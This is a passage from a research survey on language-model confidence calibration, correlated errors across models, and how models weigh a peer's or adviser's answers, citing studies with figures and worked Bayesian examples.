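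A model's stated confidence may predict correct answers well on one task but not on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, gave an average confidence of 88.3 with a standard deviation of only 5.7. It was slightly more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.14 between confidence and correctness. The correlation was +0.12 for Fable 5 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

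Small models' stated confidence often predicts correct answers less well. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57.2% correctly. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.554, little better than chance. Training a small model to reason does not by itself solve the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the sampled responses had confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

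### A specialist task: brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters whether brain MRI images showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. The images were 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Even with hindsight, the researchers could not find a confidence threshold for any model above which at most 5% of its answers about the patients were wrong. With a 10% error limit, they could keep Gemma-4-12B's answers for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's for more than 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data, stated 95% confidence on average but missed more than half of the slices with lesions. The study included no closed frontier model.

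Confidence mostly followed which answer a model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% when it answered "tumor" and 90.5% when it answered "no tumor", whether or not it was right. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence c and correctness z (1 for right, 0 for wrong) to show the consequence:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (a₁ − a₀) + W

Here q is the share of "tumor" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence in "tumor" and "no tumor" answers, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracy of those answers. W is the part that comes from higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones among cases given the same answer. Only this part reflects knowledge of individual cases.

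With W near zero, the sign of the correlation between confidence and accuracy depends on the group tested. Among the glioma patients, Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers were right 83% of the time and its "no tumor" answers about 44%, so higher confidence went with higher accuracy. Among healthy volunteers, every "tumor" answer is wrong, and the correlation was −0.82. The estimated correlation changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero in one group.

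### Why stated confidence departs from accuracy

One cause is that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Across six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, stated confidence on MMLU averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's reply. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2. This could bias a model against its peers' answers in a debate, where usually only its own answer appears in its earlier reply.

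Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also contributes to poor calibration. In all six open models, stated percentages had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) after that training than before it.

Models often contain better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence conveys. Researchers can look for this information with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from a model's internal activity. Cacioli's best probe on Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.554 for stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that 30 open models stated with the probability the models assigned to their chosen answers. Across questions within a task, the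 correlation between the two averaged only 0.135.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One direction in the models' internal activity tracked how often they solved a question, and another tracked the confidence they stated. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Qwen2.5-7B had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, as models in a debate often do, similarly constructed directions partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. None of these were reasoning models, so the result does not contradict reasoning models' strong performance on the life-expectancy task.

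Miao and Ungar then used the first signal to correct the second:

1. A probe reads the model's activity at the end of the question and predicts how often the model will solve it.
2. A calibration step adjusts that prediction to match past results.
3. The researchers add a vector to the activity while the model states its confidence, a technique called steering, with the strength chosen to bring the stated number close to the prediction.

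On mathematics problems, steering reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a peer normally lacks. The probe also works before the model has answered, so it can predict whether the model tends to solve such a question, but not whether its particular answer is correct.

A model's internal confidence affects whether it answers a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models factual questions with an option to abstain. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. In GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models, stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities each helped predict abstention when the analysis controlled for the other, although stated confidence was worse than token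 probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence therefore reflects something connected to the model's decisions. But the models were only modestly selective about which questions they answered. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain.

### What a calibration map can repair

Badly scaled confidence can still be useful if it ranks answers well. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose stated confidence was more spread out could preserve some of the ranking in their token probabilities, even when the numbers were not calibrated. A calibration map built from a model's track record can then convert each stated number into the accuracy observed at that level.

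Fable 5's results in the *Clean Scores* audit show how replacing stated confidence with measured accuracy could improve a vote. Suppose three models with that record answer a two-option question, and their errors are independent. Two choose A with 86% confidence and one chooses B with 94.5%. A majority vote picks A, and so does adding the log-odds of the stated confidences. But in the audit, answers given with confidence in the 80s were right 65% of the time, and those at 90% or more were right 94.8% of the time. With these accuracies, the log-odds are 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 for A and 2.90 for B, so B is the better answer, with a probability of 84%. The 65% comes from only 20 answers, so a real system would need a longer record.

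A map cannot create discrimination, because it gives the same output to every answer with the same stated confidence. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in that audit, it would change nearly every answer's confidence to about 83%, whether the answer was right or wrong. A map that always converts higher numbers into higher numbers preserves their order, so AUROC stays the same. A map could reverse the order for a model that is more confident when wrong, but the MRI study shows how easily such a relationship can change direction.

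The same study shows how a map can fail on new cases. About 70% of the patients' slices showed a lesion, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers were wrong. A map fitted to those slices would lower the model's usual 97% confidence in that answer to about 83%. If only 10% of the slices showed a lesion and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 81% of its "tumor" answers would be wrong, so the corrected figure should be 19%. The hard-easy effect creates a similar problem in ordinary question answering. Most of the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on science trivia and overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test. A map fitted to the trivia would raise their confidence on the logic problems, where it was already too high.

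## Whether models trained on different data know and miss different things

Deferring to a peer improves a model's accuracy only if the peer is right on some questions that the model gets wrong, and the peer's stated confidence helps identify those questions. Knowing how often the peer is right at each level of confidence is not enough. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each is right on ten questions that the other gets wrong. A model that deferred only on the ten questions where its peer alone was right would gain ten points. But if both models state 90% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, comparing their confidence does not help identify which model is right on the 20 questions where only one is.

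Different training data could give models different knowledge and make each model more confident where it knows more. For example, a model that has read more about treaties should know more treaty dates and be more confident in them than in other dates. This is hard to test directly because most developers do not publish their training data. Researchers instead compare models that differ in developer, architecture and size.

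### Comparing two models' confidence

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only the difficulty of the question. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess which questions it can answer, without attempting them, beyond what a signal shared by all models would reveal. Their 20 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and included open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

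Each model received a question and judged, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without help such as a Wikipedia passage or a worked solution. In a second version, used on every test except LegalBench, the model was told that it had answered correctly with the help and judged whether it could have done so without it.

Moran and Whiting first ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that could account for all the models' judgments. Suppose a cautious model answers yes to the 30 easiest of 100 questions, and a bold one answers yes to the 80 easiest. Their judgments differ on 50 questions, but only because their thresholds differ, since they rank the questions identically. The analysis used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely such underlying rankings match and would be 1 in this case. One scale accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD, a test of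 general knowledge, and 48% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Moran and Whiting conclude that models recalling facts largely rank questions the same way by difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The pattern was less clear on LegalBench, where a second scale accounted for almost as much of the variation as the first (31% against 36%), and the mathematics and coding data did not fit the method's assumptions.

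A model's threshold also tends to carry over from one test to the next, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Part of any gap between two models' confidence therefore reflects how confident each model usually is, whatever the question.

The shared scale poorly predicted which questions the models got right. The table shows its correlation with a similar scale for correctness, using the judgments the models made before answering. A question counts as contested if between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% answered correctly.

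| Test | Questions | Help withheld | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 1,000 | Wikipedia passage | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1,000 | Answer options | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (contract clauses) | 1,000 | Definition of the clause | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 500 | Worked solution | 0.21 | 0.00 |
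| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 1,000 | Worked solution | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 421 | Scientific background | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Most of the match came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. The match was weak or absent on contested questions, where models disagree. The main exception was MATH in the after-the-fact version, where the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34.

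### Pairwise calibration

Moran and Whiting then tested whether the more confident of two models is more likely to be right. They call this pairwise calibration and measure it with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation across questions between the difference in the two models' confidence and the difference in their correctness. Suppose that on each of 20 questions, exactly one of two models says it can answer, and exactly one gives the right answer. Model A says it can answer ten of the questions, and model B the other ten. If the confident model is right on eight of each ten, pairwise calibration is 0.6. If it is right on five of each ten, pairwise calibration is zero, and choosing the more confident model is no better than tossing a coin.

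The average across all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. In the simplified example, 0.037 would mean that the more confident model was right 52% of the time. The real calculation also includes questions on which the models differ in confidence but not correctness, or in correctness but not confidence, so 52% is a rough estimate.

Even this small effect may come from differences in overall accuracy. For example, a model that refuses every question is never right and never the more confident of a pair, so its pairwise calibration with a peer depends entirely on how well the peer separates easy questions from hard ones. To remove such effects, Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, and pairwise calibration disappeared on every test except MATH.

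They also calculated how high pairwise calibration would be if the two models found different questions hard but each model's confidence still matched its own accuracy as well as it does now. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgment with its result. On every test except MATH, pairwise calibration was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. So most of the correct information in one model's confidence is also in any other model's. According to Moran and Whiting, Claude's assessment of itself is as likely to describe Gemini's performance as Claude's own.

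On MATH, average pairwise calibration was 0.072, and several pairs exceeded 0.3. The effect came from pairs that combined a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, whose median was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models, or of two non-reasoning models, showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it on the spot and based their judgment on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting exclude such judgments because they were looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on trying. That distinction matters less for deference. A peer that has worked through a problem has a good basis for its confidence, which gives a model that hasn't a reason to defer. When both had tried, the more confident model was not detectably more likely to be right.

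Other models' confidence can still help a model judge how hard a question is. Moran and Whiting chose one or two models for each test, asked each for its yes-or-no judgment 20 times, and used the share of yes answers to predict whether that model was correct. The average judgment of all the models was a better predictor in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.622 for Haiku's own judgments. A model can use such an average to recognize that its answer is doubtful, but not to decide which peer to believe.

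The reasoning that models wrote before their yes-or-no judgments was sometimes more informative than the judgments themselves. A simple formula using features of the question and of that reasoning, such as its length and hedging words, beat the models' own judgments on three of the six tests. On LegalBench, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.788 for a Gemini Flash model, whose own judgments scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

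These results apply only partly to a debate. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure can give the same yes-or-no judgment, which hides the difference that stated confidence is meant to show. The models also made each judgment before answering or about a hypothetical attempt, whereas a peer in a debate has already answered and states how sure it is of that answer. Moran and Whiting's findings are therefore stronger evidence about which model to ask than about which of two finished answers to accept. They also did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

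### Predicting another model's correctness

If a model has private knowledge of its own abilities, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to each predict whether its own answers and the other's would be correct on MMLU questions. One version of each predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the response. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

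| Predictor | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, with response | Llama's correctness, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, including both columns about Llama. Its advantage was largest when it was given Llama's responses, probably because it can answer more questions correctly (it scores 83.5% on MMLU, and Llama scores 78.3%). When given only the question, Qwen led by 0.031 in predicting its own correctness and by 0.006 in predicting Llama's. The difference between these leads may reflect a slight advantage in predicting oneself, but it is small enough that it could be noise.

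Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in models without special training either. Mistral-7B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.844 on the same answers. The judge's ability mattered much more than whether it had written the answer. A strong model can often judge a weaker peer's answer better than the peer can, so the weaker model may have good reason to accept the stronger model's opinion of that answer.

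A model can also learn to predict another model's correctness from records of past answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. It then predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for a confidence score from Llama's own token probabilities. It also worked on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, with 0.876 against 0.643. Most of this skill came from judging questions and answers rather than from knowledge of particular models. In a version that was given only the chosen option, removing the name of the model being judged lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%.

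### The search for private knowledge

Tests like these could overlook private knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. An outside model that internally represents its own chance of success will also predict a similar model's success fairly well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. It therefore tested predictions separately on the questions that only one model got right.

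Ashuach and colleagues used probes that read a model's internal activity at the end of a question, before it answered, to predict whether a given model would be right. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across all questions, a probe of another model did as well as a probe of the model itself in most cases. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the probe of the model itself predicted better for all three models on all three factual datasets. This advantage first appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. The researchers link it to whether the particular model manages to retrieve a fact. They found no such advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, probes of other models often did better.

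The factual advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B as another possible outside model, the advantage for the three smaller models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. Judging from their figures, even the self-probes scored only around 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, little better than chance.

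The comparison also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, one model is always right and the other wrong by construction, so any sign that the outside model will succeed suggests the wrong prediction for the other model. The gap is still evidence of information specific to one model, but part of it may come from the outside probe being misled rather than from the self-probe doing well.

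This result is compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because a model can have slight private knowledge of which facts it will recall without expressing it in a yes-or-no answer. In earlier tests on small models, probes similarly separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. A peer can use this private knowledge only if the model includes it in its message.

Models seem to have information about how they make decisions that other models lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, for instance one who differed only in age. Predictors that saw the explanations made 11%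 to 37% fewer errors.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more helpful for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the same measure. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also showed one.

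However, these experiments measured how well an explanation predicts a model's next answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model that assumes every older patient has heart disease, and explains that it does, would be easy to predict but often wrong. Its explanation can help another model find the faulty rule, but doesn't justify trusting its confidence.

### How often models make the same mistake

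Private knowledge matters less if models usually get the same things wrong. The largest measurement of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing MMLU results for 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and multiple-choice results for 349 open models on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong options were chosen at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

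Shared mistakes also make it harder for models to check one another. When Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, they overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

Numerical estimates show a similar overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two runs of the same model and at 0.591 between different models. By the formula for partly dependent sources, two runs of one model are equivalent to 1.05 independent estimates, and two different models are equivalent to 1.26. A different model is therefore a better peer than a second run of the same one, but the gain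 from each additional model shrinks quickly, and 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent estimates.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlations probably overstate how many mistakes the models share, because when an event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen, every forecaster who said 70% has the same error without having made a mistake. But the same effect applies to human forecasters, and the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

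*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Among the questions both models got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 (67%, against 31% expected by chance), as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71%, against 38%) and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, against 27%). The chance rates account for how often each model picked each wrong letter. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On these shared mistakes, the models repeated their wrong answers in most of their samples. The numbers are small, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

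Preferences for particular letters can create false overlap between models in multiple-choice tests. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even with the options shuffled. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models. That result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, without which the effect was smaller. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain most of the overlap among strong models, and Ding's chance figures already allow for it.

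The second check covers Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is never lower than the rate at which two random failing models match, so it should not be compared directly with the 60% on HELM.

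A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 models guessing independently among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure alone is therefore little evidence that the models know different things, although Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the group as a whole knows the answers.

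### Which models overlap most

Kim and colleagues used regression to find which traits predict shared mistakes. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Sharing a company added 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate was about 74%, even for different companies. On HuggingFace, shared origins mattered more. Sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, while a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 5.0. Models of similar size also made the same mistakes more often.

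Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, despite their outward differences. Another likely reason is that strong models guess less often than weak ones. Two guesses among three wrong options match a third of the time. More of a strong model's errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and other strong models miss these questions in the same way. In the Colombian test, for example, no model chose the correct "both" or "none" option on two of the hardest questions, and almost all of them missed a question whose answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

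Flawed questions explain only part of the error that models share. In the study of Fermi problems, 5.5% of the questions were flagged as having possible errors in the answer key, and removing them changed the models' average shared error on each question by only 5.3%. When models choose the same tempting wrong option, they share a real mistake, and a model gains nothing by deferring to a peer that made the same choice. Agreement between two accurate models should therefore raise their confidence less than their accuracy suggests.

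### Developers, architectures and training data

None of these studies of shared mistakes trained otherwise identical models on different data, so none isolates the effect of training data. The main regression by Kim and colleagues includes company and, for open models, architecture, but not training data. Two models from one company may share data, but they may also share training methods, or one may have learned from the other's output. The 2-point effect of company on HELM therefore does not measure the effect of shared data.

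Models from different companies may still share training data. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Shared training data is one possible cause of this agreement, but outsiders cannot check it.

Evidence about model families is mixed too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between error overlap within families and across them. It lists similar training text, the nature of the questions and errors in the answer key as possible causes. Ding gives a similar list for the GPQA results.

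Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, and inferred that ability matters more than shared training. But their measure counts shared correct answers as agreement, so two accurate models can look alike without making the same mistakes. Opus was right on 86.9% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so they had to agree on at least 77%. Sonnet was right on 80.3%, so the minimum for Opus and Sonnet was only 67%.

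When training data are unknown, a model's writing can give some indication of how it will fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in this way:

1. Each model responded repeatedly to the same 100 open-ended prompts.
2. A compression program measured how much shorter two models' responses became when compressed together. Responses with similar patterns compress well together.
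3. The researchers removed the part of the similarity that came only from how often each character appeared.
4. They tested whether the remaining distance predicted shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks, after accounting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning.

Models with less similar patterns shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.216. The overlap in mistakes was measured on a scale where 0 is what chance predicts, given each model's error rate and how likely the other models were to choose each question's wrong options. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, so even dissimilar models shared more mistakes than chance predicts. The differences in patterns may reflect training data, but also later training, prompts or how a model samples its words.

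A peer's extra knowledge can also come from a source that is easier to verify, such as later training data or a document in its prompt. One question in the Colombian test depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. Two other questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given.

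## Experiments that tell a model how reliable its peer is

A track record would show a model how much weight a peer's answer deserves, but most messages from peers come without one. Several groups of researchers have added information about the peer's reliability to the prompt and measured how much the model's answers changed. This information might be an accuracy figure, a history of earlier answers, a description of the peer or the name of the team's expert.

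### An adviser with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues invented an adviser and varied its accuracy as stated in the prompt.

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option.
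2. A second prompt introduced another language model and said that its answers were right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, contradicted it, or appeared only as "xx".
3. The same prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".
4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded its probabilities again.

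In the main tests, Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations. Working alone, it got about 76% of such questions right. Its confidence came from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy, rather than from a stated number.

Gemma switched answers more often when the opposing adviser had a higher stated accuracy. It also switched more often when its first answer was hidden. After opposing advice, it switched in 85.0% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. Across all kinds of advice, it switched in 32.5% of trials with the answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it had no new information about the city.

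Gemma was not simply copying the visible answer. When shown a wrong answer as its own on an easy task, picking the even number out of two, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The effect of seeing the answer depended on whose it appeared to be. When the prompt credited the first answer to another language model, Gemma changed it about as often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

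In trials where Gemma couldn't see its first answer, Kumaran and colleagues also measured the confidence level at which opposing advice changed half of its answers. A Bayesian would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence, so that level should equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence at which a Bayesian is indifferent | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
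|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right 50% of the time on two-option questions does no better than chance, so its advice should have no influence. Gemma gave that advice roughly the weight a Bayesian would give an adviser with 77% accuracy. A small part of this influence may come from Gemma answering the question again, since it also changed about 12% of its hidden answers when it received no advice.

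### One update worked by hand

Suppose the model is 75% confident that Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 degrees, and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% answers 25.3. In log-odds, the model starts at 1.10 and subtracts 0.85, which leaves 0.25, or 56%. It should keep its answer but lower its confidence by 19 points. If the adviser agrees, the model adds 0.85 and ends at 87.5%, a rise of 12.5 points.

Kumaran and colleagues divided the actual change in confidence by the Bayesian change. When the first answer was hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for agreeing advice. In this example, those ratios would lower the model's confidence from 75% to 27% after disagreement, so it would switch, and raise it to 89% after agreement.

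When the adviser is 50% accurate, the Bayesian change is zero, so the ratio is undefined. At 100% accuracy, the ratio for opposing advice cannot exceed 1, because confidence cannot fall below zero. The excess over 1 must therefore come from advisers with accuracies between 50% and 100%.

When Gemma could see its first answer, its two errors partly canceled out. Opposing advice then had about twice the proper effect, which would lower a confidence of 75% by 37.5 points, but seeing its own answer would add back 21, leaving 58.5%, close to the correct 56%. The errors did not balance this way in GPT-4o, which switched in 83.8% of trials with opposing advice even when its first answer was visible. Its final confidence in that answer averaged 25 points below the Bayesian figure.

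Other models also overreacted to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, the ratios for opposing and agreeing advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1-preview gave no token probabilities, but its switching rates under opposing advice resembled those of Gemma 3 12B (81.8% for o1-preview with the first answer hidden and 36.2% with it visible).

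Stated confidence might move differently from token probabilities. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities track evidence and correctness, while stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer.

### An adviser trained on the same data

The prompt described the adviser as "trained on exactly the same dataset", but the Bayesian benchmark uses only the adviser's stated accuracy and treats its advice as independent. An adviser trained on the same data would probably share some of the model's errors, which would change the correct updates. The table shows the effect for questions that the model gets right 75% of the time and the adviser 70%.

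| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.5% | 60% |
| Only the model right | 22.5% | 15% |
| Only the adviser right | 17.5% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 7.5% | 15% |
| Correct confidence after disagreement | 56% | 60% |
| Correct confidence after agreement | 87.5% | 80% |

With this much overlap, disagreement should lower the model's confidence by 15 points instead of 19, so the 48-point drop in the worked example is an even larger overreaction. Agreement should raise confidence by only 5 points, so the 14-point rise that looked almost right under independence would be nearly three times as large as it should be.

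When the adviser is more accurate than the model, overlap in their errors means the model should lose more confidence after a disagreement, rather than less. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 25% if their errors are independent, but to 20% if both are wrong on 5% of questions. This could justify some of the strong reaction to highly accurate advisers.

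It is unclear whether Gemma took "the same dataset" to mean its own training data or the list of city latitudes that the prompt had just mentioned. The second reading would make the adviser a specialist. Kumaran and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their results cannot show whether it had any effect. There was also no real adviser, and the opposing advice was wrong whenever Gemma's first answer was right, about 76% of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests how a model uses information about reliability, not whether using it improves accuracy.

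Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a more general benchmark, which accounts for which mistakes a source tends to make. If a source proposes answer v, the log-odds of v against another answer y should rise by:

log(r / (1 − r)) − log ν(v | y)

Here r is the source's accuracy, and ν(v | y) is the probability that the source answers v when it is wrong and the right answer is y. If the source's wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, accuracy alone determines the update. If the source often gives one particular wrong answer, that answer deserves less weight than the source's overall accuracy suggests. With two options, there is only one possible wrong answer, so accuracy alone is again enough.

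In tests of twelve models from four families, Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily accepted wrong answers they were already inclined to give. A peer prone to the same errors will tend to propose those answers, so it can be most persuasive when both models are wrong. The same evidence could also help a weak model and harm a strong one.

The models gave too little weight to their own initial views. On arithmetic problems, they multiplied the log-odds of their original answers by 0.20 to 0.65, where a Bayesian would use 1. This could help explain Gemma's behavior. With a weight of 0.4, a confidence of 75% contributes 0.44 in log-odds instead of 1.10. If the model also treats a 70% adviser as if it were 83% accurate, its confidence ends at about 88% when the adviser agrees and 24% when the adviser disagrees, close to the 89% and 27% in the worked example. But the weights and the ratios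 come from different tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Trust built up over earlier rounds

A model that has worked with a peer before can judge that peer by its earlier answers. For *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. They tested five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and later trained them to handle peers better.

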